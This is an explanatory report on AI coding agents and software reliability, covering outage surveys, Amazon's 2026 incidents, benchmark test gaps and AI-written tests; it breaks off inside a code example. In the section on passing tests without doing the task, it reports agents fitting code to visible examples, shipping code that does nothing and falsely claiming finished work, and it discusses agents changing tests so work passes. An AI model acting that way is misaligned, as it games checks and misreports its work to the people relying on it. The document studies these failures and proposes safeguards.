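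Faros also disputes DORA's view of who is at risk, reporting that organisations with strong engineering practices before AI had the same decline in quality as everyone else. If that is right, good practice may help a company get more out of AI without protecting it from the extra failures. The Adidas pilot is compatible with this, because it measured only the gains.

Failures also appear to have risen at an earlier stage, when code is built and tested. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, analysed 28 million automated runs and found that activity had risen 59% while the share of successful builds had fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. These failures were caught before they reached customers, though. Agents may also submit unfinished work to see what breaks, which would lower the success rate without making production less safe.

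### Surveys of outages linked to AI

Several companies have surveyed managers about whether AI has caused failures in production, and most managers say it has. These surveys record what managers believe, and each company sells a remedy for the problem it asked about.

The research firm Coleman Parkes ran a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). In July and August 2026, it questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the US in March 2026 for Qodo, which sells AI code review.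 In that survey, 89% reported at least one AI-related production incident, and one in four reported a complete outage that they blamed directly on AI-generated code.

These percentages would be high even if AI-written code were no worse than human-written code. Suppose AI writes half of a company's changes, and its changes are as likely to fail as human ones. If changes cause three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves an AI-written change is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of incidents grows. Managers also had to decide for themselves what "linked to" meant in the question, and most managers don't trace the causes of incidents themselves. The Qodo survey took place while Amazon's outages, and AI's supposed part in them, were in the news, which may have influenced the answers.

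Asking about trends is a little more informative. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of technology leaders reported more incidents from AI-generated code once it shipped, yet 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review. New Relic sells monitoring software and surveyed only 200 people. Faros argues that the leaders are judging by appearances, because AI code looks polished and its faults are hard to see. That may be part of it, but the leaders could also be right on both points, since slightly better code will still cause more incidents if there is twice as much of it.

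### The Amazon outages

The best-documented dispute over AI's part in production failures concerns Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, summarises Financial Times reporting that the site had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for about six hours. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout.

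Amazon called its retail engineers to a meeting about the outages. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully worked out safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed before the meeting.

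Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It acknowledged that in one of them an engineer had followed wrong advice from an AI tool, which had drawn it from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon did not date that incident, but it was probably the 2 March outage, because the documents described by NDTV name Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as a partial cause.

If so, the failure with a known link to AI was by far the smaller of the two. According to the documents, 6.3 million orders were lost on 5 March because somebody deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had that process, but it had no technical safeguard to block unapproved changes.

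In the wiki incident, up-to-date documentation would have removed the source of the bad advice. In its own explanation, Amazon gave more weight to a second weakness, that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. A check on the engineer's action, or a limit on how much of the site it could affect, might have contained the damage whether the bad advice came from an AI tool, a colleague or the wiki itself.

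The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. Business Insider's documents, as NDTV describes them, set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the systems that matter most to customers. For each change to those systems, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks of the company's reliability rules. These requirements applied to code changes in general, which could reconcile the two accounts. Amazon could truthfully deny that it had singled out engineers who used AI, even though the new approvals would cover most of their work on critical systems.

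In December 2025, a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, use to track their spending went down in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which determines what a user or tool is allowed to do, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

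Both accounts may be accurate, because an agent can act on a live system only if someone has given it access. Tests and code review don't cover actions taken directly on a live system. The missing safeguards were narrower permissions and a second person's approval, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

### When a failure counts as caused by AI

Much of the argument over Amazon is about what "caused by AI" means. Amazon reports no failures in March caused by AI-written code, and one that an AI tool's output helped cause. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, mocked it for denying that AI wrote the faulty code while admitting that an AI tool had contributed to a failure.

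Whether the failure would have happened without AI matters more to someone deciding whether to use these tools, but it is much harder to establish. Without AI, the engineer might have found the old wiki page and made the same mistake, or might have noticed how old the page was. Its age is easy to miss when a tool passes on the advice without its source.

Comparing incident rates would be more useful than arguing about one case. Amazon has said that it has not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has not released the data needed to check this. To make the claim testable, Amazon would have to publish the number of incidents with and without AI involvement, the number of changes of each kind, and some measure of how risky those changes were.

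The number of outages in one bad week also can't show whether AI had made the site less reliable, because outages that come close together can have different causes. The briefing note described a trend, but Amazon later called the March incidents separate and unrelated, and the internal documents give different causes for the failures of 2 March and 5 March.

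## Does passing the tests show that the code is correct?

Passing the tests is good evidence that code works on the examples in them, but it doesn't show that the code is correct. When researchers tested AI-written fixes more thoroughly, between a tenth and a quarter of those that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong. Some tests also fail correct code. A project's existing tests are still very valuable, because agents seem to build on their own earlier code about as well as on human code, as long as their earlier code still passes all of those tests.

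### What a passing test shows

After a fix, tests that failed because of the fault must pass, which shows that the fix works in the cases tested. Tests that passed before must still pass, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else they check. The same requirements apply to a new feature, whose tests should fail at first only because the feature doesn't exist yet.

Written as code, the two obvious tests for the refund function look like this:

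```
def test_partial_refund():
    order = Order("Ada", amount_paid=100)
    refund(order, 60)
    assert order.refunds == [60]

def test_excessive_refund():
    order = Order("Ada", amount_paid=100)
    with pytest.raises(RefundError):
        refund(order, 150)
```

The first test checks that the shop recorded the refund, and the second passes only if the function raises an error. A stand-in replaces the payment step during the tests so that no money moves. Both tests failed before the agent wrote the function, and both pass now. If the rest of the suite still passes, the function has met both requirements despite the double refund.

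### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. The first refund test runs every line of the function except the one that raises the error, and the second test runs that line. Coverage is therefore 100%, even though the double refund is still there. Coverage doesn't reveal the fault because it measures only existing code, and the fault is a missing calculation.

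Low coverage is more informative, because a line could do anything if no test runs it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none. Some of this is unavoidable, since old tests can't call functions that were added later. But when the existing tests run none of the changed lines, a pass is almost no evidence that the new code is correct.

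Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool makes small, deliberate changes to the code and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails, and has a gap if they all pass.

The refund rule allows a refund of at most the amount paid. One mutant changes "at most" to "less than" by replacing `>` with `>=` in the code. The first test refunds 60 dollars on a 100-dollar order, which both versions allow, and the second tries to refund 150 dollars, which both reject, so neither test detects the change. A test that refunds exactly 100 dollars does detect it, because the original function allows that refund and the mutant rejects it.

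Even a suite that catches every mutant can miss the double refund, because mutants only alter code that exists. Mutation testing becomes more useful here once somebody has fixed the function so that it adds the earlier refunds to the new one. A mutant that changes the plus sign in that sum to a minus would still pass all three tests, because the change makes no difference on an order with no earlier refunds. The team would see from this uncaught mutant that it needs a test with two refunds.

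In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used mutation testing, planting 1,962 small bugs in fixes that recent AI models had written for well-known open-source projects. The tests that came with each task caught 77.1% of the bugs, while older tests in the same files caught 45.6%. Some planted bugs make no practical difference, so a perfect score isn't realistic, but these results still suggest that good projects have sizeable gaps in their tests.

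The same researchers also undid each block of code in the agents' fixes separately and reran the tests. On average, about 11% of the blocks in a fix could be undone without any test failing, yet nearly nine in ten of those they examined further did change how the program behaved. In human fixes, about 14% of the blocks could be undone without a test failing, so the tests left some of the code unchecked whether an agent or a person wrote it.

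### How many passing fixes are wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. An agent gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it was before the fix. It is graded on tests it never sees, taken from the pull request in which the project's own developers fixed the bug. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose with the help of software engineers. Because working developers wrote the tests, the results are also some evidence about ordinary test suites.

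*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines fixes that three AI tools wrote and that passed these tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all the available test files in each project, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed.

The researchers then used an AI model to write tests that would give different results on the tool's fix and the developers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they found such a difference for 260 of 877 fixes. A fix that behaves differently isn't always wrong, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

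They estimated from this that about 11% of all the passing fixes were wrong. If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 were wrong. Another 23 fixes failed the full test suite without showing up in the comparison, for a total of 97 of 877. This estimate counts only the clear errors. If all the unsettled cases were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

One of the wrong fixes was in SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting on, SymPy failed to create valid points and wrongly reported that their coordinates were imaginary numbers. The AI tool changed the code to skip the check whenever that setting was on. The error went away and the tests passed, but SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

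In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more errors by strengthening the tests. They added tests for code near each fix that the existing tests had not run. They also had an AI model write plausible but wrong fixes and then write tests to expose them, which is a form of mutation testing. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 fixes from the 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

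Whether a fix is wrong can depend on expectations that the request doesn't state. In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, and 25 of the agents' fixes would fail if somebody had entered the password as a number. The developers had handled this case, but the bug report didn't mention numbers and the original tests used only a text password.

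The highest figure comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,854 passing fixes from a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A fix counted as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script gave the same result on the original code and the developers' fix but a different one on the agent's fix. This rule detects only regressions, so it misses fixes that are merely incomplete. By this rule, 26.1% of the fixes were wrong. Two of the researchers checked 15 of these cases, and one agreed that the fix was wrong in 10 and the other in 12, so the rule may count some sound fixes as wrong.

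These studies used different models, tasks and extra tests, so their figures don't show whether agents are getting better or worse. In the most recent study, *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5. They collected 212 changes that real projects had merged and then found to contain a defect, typically about three months later. They gave agents the original task for each change and tested whether the resulting code behaved as requested and whether it had the defect found later.

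On average, the agents passed the original tests on 60.7% of the tasks, but they both passed those tests and avoided the later defect on only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the solutions that passed the original tests therefore failed the tests for the later defect (1 − 14.8 ÷ 60.7 ≈ 0.76). This shows how often a hard-to-foresee defect can get past a project's tests, but not that people would do better, because the researchers chose only tasks where the original developers had made the mistake. When the researchers told the agents about the defect, the agents succeeded 91.2% of the time.

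A contributor to pytest, a popular testing tool, changed it to recognise a virtual environment (a folder holding one project's Python packages) by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and review, but environments made with the conda tool didn't have that file. About three weeks after the merge, users reported that pytest was picking up test files from their installed packages. As with the double refund, the repair was easy once somebody had thought of the case.

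### Would maintainers merge a fix that passes?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, put this question to open-source maintainers in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. These came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

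The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model scored 50% if maintainers would merge its fixes for 34% of the tasks. After this adjustment, the merge score was on average 24.2 percentage points below the score from the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' changes that had passed the tests.

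Only part of this gap consists of wrong code. Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers rejected more of its changes for not solving the problem. On many tasks where an earlier model's changes had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus's changes passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

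METR notes several limits to these results. The agents had one attempt at each task, while a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. The merge score seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they came out.

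The newest models may do considerably better, but the study is still a useful warning for a team that wants to merge any code that passes its tests, because tests usually don't check whether the code will be maintainable.

### When tests reject correct code

A test can also be too strict. If a refund test required the exact error message "Refund exceeds amount paid", a function that refused the same refunds with "Refund is too large" would fail, even though nobody had asked for particular wording.

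This happens often on SWE-bench. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report. A correct fix that used any other name would fail.

METR's study had checked a small sample of fixes that failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI looked only at tasks its model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to be.

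In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice later in the year after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A researcher working with AI agents found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some of these tasks reject correct code, while others have tests that are too weak or instructions that are misleading. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since overly strict tests lower its own models' scores.

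By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests explain some of this. A model may also guess the detail that a test requires or remember it from training. On one Verified task, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added an option called `edit_only`. The tests required this option, but the bug report didn't ask for it.

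In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) independently reached similar figures. They had two AI models look for tests that check details not stated in the task, and both models flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the Pro tasks. When the researchers loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed fixes passed. Some of those fixes are probably wrong, because looser tests accept more incorrect fixes as well as more correct ones. When the researchers loosened the tests in the same way on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

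Overly strict tests do less harm in everyday work, where an agent can usually read the tests and match the details they check. But they also fail after harmless changes, such as rewording an error message. A person then has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong, and a team that sees many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

### When agents build on their own changes

Most of the studies above cover a single change to code that people wrote. In a real project, each change becomes the starting point for the next. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that measures how earlier changes affect later work.

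They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. The instructions and tests were the same both times, so the difference in success shows the effect of the inherited code. They tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

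The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own changes. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the difference grew to 14.0 points. The table shows how often the agents solved the new task and passed all the earlier tests, depending on whether their own code already failed some of those earlier tests.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Later tasks | Starting from the developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
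|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The agents did slightly better on their own code, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The tasks in the bottom row are easier than those in the middle row, so only figures within the same row can be compared fairly.

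The gap in the middle row is partly due to how success was measured, because an agent that inherited a broken test had to repair it to succeed, even though nobody had told it that anything was broken. But the agents also did worse on the new tasks themselves. Their success rate on these was 7.6 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

In one project, python_unidiff, an agent's mistake in one task spread to the next. The first task was to add a function that reads a list of code changes from a piece of text. The agent split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text as well. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty method into the new place and failed again.

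Code that passes every earlier test can still cause failures later. Another project, parse_crontab, needed to work with Python 3, which had dropped a command that the code used. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When the researchers added later project code that used the old command, eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version.

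Newer and stronger models have the same problem over longer sequences. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 sequences of 20 requests each. The final code passed all the tests in 51% of attempts on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Depending on the model, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts. Even if each request had only a 4% chance of going wrong, the chance that all 20 would go right is 0.96^20, or about 44%.

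The two Amazon researchers also found that a request was about twice as likely to fail if it built on broken code. When the existing code had passed every check, the models did nearly as well with their own code as with human code, and the gap was under four points for every model. This agrees closely with SWE-Maintain, which used weaker models and different projects.

### Running the whole suite on every change

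These results are a strong reason to run all of a project's tests after every change an agent makes, and to fix any new failures before starting the next task. Pan and colleagues recommend much the same, though their experiment doesn't test this advice directly, because the agents couldn't see or run the hidden tests.

After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%, and a repaired fault no longer made the next request more likely to fail. Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message, and a test suite provides those names automatically. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of sequences in which something broke along the way, so the whole suite has to run again after a repair.

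Running only the tests for a new feature is not enough, because the change can break existing code. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark based on software for numerical computing, 44% to 65% of failed attempts, depending on the agent, broke a test that had passed before. In some of these attempts, all the tests that the agent had added passed. In *RepoClean* (2026), where agents had to remove obsolete code, all seven models broke test files that had been passing.

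Agents also can't always run the old tests themselves. *ANTE* (2026) describes an agent that changed how Django checks logins. It tried to run the login tests, but a missing component and then a wrong setting stopped them, so it submitted the change after trying only its own small script. The change passed the tests for the task but broke logins for sites with custom user accounts. Continuous integration would normally catch this, because it runs the tests on a machine already set up for them, and the team can block the merge if any fail or don't run.

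The full test suite for a large codebase may take hours to run. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave the agent a list of the tests each change was most likely to affect. On 100 tasks with a small model, the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. When they told the agent to write tests first but didn't say which existing tests to check, the share rose to 9.94%.

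Two tasks account for most of the improvement. They contributed 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests (the total fell from 562 to 155), and in one of them the agent with the list made no code change at all. The share of changes that broke at least one test didn't fall. A list of likely tests is still a sensible way to give an agent quick feedback while it works, but on this evidence it can't replace a full test run before merging.

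Running the full test suite can only catch bugs that its tests cover, so its value depends on the tests the team adds over time. Whoever fixes the double refund bug should also add a test that makes two refunds on one order. If an agent later rewrites the function and it no longer accounts for earlier refunds, that test will fail before the change reaches a customer.

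## Can AI write the tests for its own code?

AI can write useful tests for its own code, but they are fairly weak evidence that the code is correct. If a model misreads a request, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, so the tests will pass. It helps to have the model write the tests first, from the request alone, and to keep some tests where it can't see or change them. Teams can also check a general rule on many random inputs, or compare the code's output with that of a program they already trust. These two methods depend less on anyone thinking of the right example.

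### When the code and the tests share a mistake

The agent that wrote the refund function treated the limit as applying to each refund separately. If the team asks the same agent for more tests, it might write this one:

```
def test_two_partial_refunds():
    order = Order("Ada", amount_paid=100)
    refund(order, 60)
    refund(order, 60)
    assert order.refunds == [60, 60]
```

The test makes two refunds on one order, the case that exposes the defect, but it checks for the wrong result. It passes now and will fail as soon as somebody fixes the function. An agent told to keep every test passing might then undo the fix.

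*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) defines a "misguided" test as one that passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. In one example, a faulty Java function for comparing text treated "abc" stored in one type of object as different from "abc" stored in another. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the two to be different.

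In one study, 11 models from 2025 wrote tests for faulty and corrected versions of 318 methods (functions) from real Java projects. When the models saw the faulty version, they wrote significantly more misguided tests and fewer tests that found the bug.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

One option is to have somebody else write the tests. Suppose the two authors' mistakes are unrelated. If the code is wrong in one case in 100, and the test author expects the wrong result in one case in 100, both should be wrong in only one case in 10,000.

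The classic test of this assumption is from 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

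Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the tests and failures are independent, the probability that none fails on a given test is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. That comes to about 127 of the million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

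Some of the shared mistakes were simple oversights. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up.

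*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those passed all of the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

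Those numbers understate the overlap, because most of the predicted 115 comes from one poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the prediction would be about 31, but the other programs would still have failed together on at least 419 inputs. That is roughly 13 times the prediction, compared with about 10 times for the students.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both sometimes failed, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

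*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern outside programming. On multiple-choice questions, models' wrong answers overlapped more when the models came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. If that also holds for code, using a second model to write tests may become less helpful as models improve.

A second author still helps. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), where agents write tests to find bugs planted in Python libraries, 16 combinations of model and instructions together reliably found 99.5% of the bugs, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination.

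### How good AI-written tests are

In one part of *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, agents write tests for 90 pieces of existing open-source code. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when the researchers replace it with a version that does nothing, a crude form of mutation testing. An AI judge also checks whether the tests cover everything experienced engineers listed as essential. GPT-5.4 did best, completing 44% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39% to 43%, depending on the software it ran in.

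Some of the tests could hardly fail. One task was about a function that applies a user's rules to incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that had already been read, so the function had nothing to do and correctly returned 0. The test still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function body with "return 0". A better test would start with unread messages and check that the function marks them as read.

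Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents mostly test what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or what should stay the same. Such tests would probably miss the double refund, because it is something the function should not do. But on a smaller set of 30 test-writing tasks, each Claude Opus release from August 2025 to April 2026 did better than the one before.

The largest recent study of how well AI-written tests can tell good fixes from bad ones is *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 82,579 fixes that coding agents had written for 619 programming tasks. The projects' official tests accepted 27,749 of them and rejected the rest. Agents then wrote their own tests for each task, and the researchers ran those tests on every fix for that task.

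| Model | Tests fail before the official fix and pass after it | Wrong fixes rejected | Correct fixes accepted | Tasks with every result right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
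| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 53.6% | 3.7% |

The last column applies a very strict standard, which helps explain the poor results. The average task has 133 fixes, and one wrong result is enough to fail it. Even tests that classified each fix correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 133 right on only about 26% of tasks (0.99^133 ≈ 0.26). The researchers also removed tasks that test-writing agents found easy, so results should be better on ordinary work. The differences among the top three models in that column are small enough that they could be due to chance.

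The middle columns are more useful to a team. Suppose an agent produces 200 fixes, half of them correct, and GPT-5.6-sol's tests classify them at the rates in the table. About 50 correct fixes would pass, along with at most 11 wrong ones, so a fix that passes has about an 81% chance of being correct. But of the roughly 139 that don't pass, about 50 would be correct. An agent that relies on its own tests could waste a lot of time repairing code that already works.

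One of GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted a fix that the official tests rejected, and rejected another that they accepted. The bug was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start if a certain setting listed more than one network address. The agent's test accepted the first fix because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It rejected the second because it required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report didn't mention the order of the addresses or the empty setting. As with the benchmarks in the previous section, some of these disagreements are about what the request meant.

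### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent working towards a set of tests may write code that does little beyond passing them. Wang, Qian and colleagues measured this in *AgentSWE* (2026), a set of 25 tasks in which coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents. In the building tasks, the coding agent can see two example cases and check its work against them. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases, which include requirements stated in the written request but missing from the examples.

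Products that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Some were fitted too closely to the examples, and others contained code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. The coding agents also claimed to have finished work when their records showed they hadn't. Giving the agents more examples, a ready-made design, an instruction to test their work or a longer limit for each case changed the scores, but scores on the hidden cases stayed low.

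This gap doesn't measure how often agents cheat deliberately, because the tasks were very hard and an agent that tried honestly but overlooked half of the requirements would show the same gap. The cause doesn't matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the code, since either way the visible score is a poor indicator of whether the product works.

The simplest protection is to stop the agent that writes the code from changing the tests that check it. Continuous integration can run the tests from a protected copy, so the agent's edits to them have no effect. SWE Atlas, in its tasks on reorganising code, checks that the agent hasn't modified any test files. A complete ban would be impractical in everyday work because some tests are wrong. For example, whoever fixes the double refund also has to remove the misguided test above. A team can instead require a person to approve any change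 to an existing test.

Hidden tests protect against code that works only on the visible examples. In AgentSWE, the hidden tests never enter the coding agent's workspace, and the researchers freeze the finished product before running those tests. A company could keep its own acceptance tests in a separate repository that the agent can't read. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, described in the previous section, agents repaired more code when they knew which tests had failed, but each detail the company reveals makes the tests less hidden. It is probably best to keep a few tests for the final check and never use them for feedback.

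### Writing the tests before the code

An agent can't copy a mistake from code it hasn't seen. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short programming exercises, and kept only the solutions that gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

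Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. All five models did better without the code. Giving them the description as well as the code hardly helped, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code when they could see it.

Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its work, it wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but those tests caught fewer faults. Coverage was usually above 95% whichever method the models used, so it didn't show that some sets of tests were much weaker.

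The researchers chose the fault in each exercise that was hardest to detect, and they used small models, so 25% is not a typical success rate. But the result does show the limits of writing tests first, because the same model had already gone wrong on the same description and may well misread it again in a new conversation.

Often code exists but nobody wrote down what it should do. Zhao and colleagues had the model first describe what the code was probably meant to do, and then write tests from that description without looking at the code. This produced fewer misguided tests and found more bugs. Adding the description without removing the code made little difference. On correct code, the approach raised about as many false alarms as the usual method.

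These descriptions can still inherit the bug, and a good description doesn't guarantee good tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that working out expected results from a written description improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable.

### Checking one rule on many random inputs

In property-based testing, the author writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool looks for an input that breaks it. The rule for the shop is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Using Hypothesis, a popular tool for Python, the test could look like this:

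```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100)))
def test_total_refunds(amounts):
    order = Order("Ada", amount_paid=100)
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            refund(order, amount)
        except RefundError:
            pass
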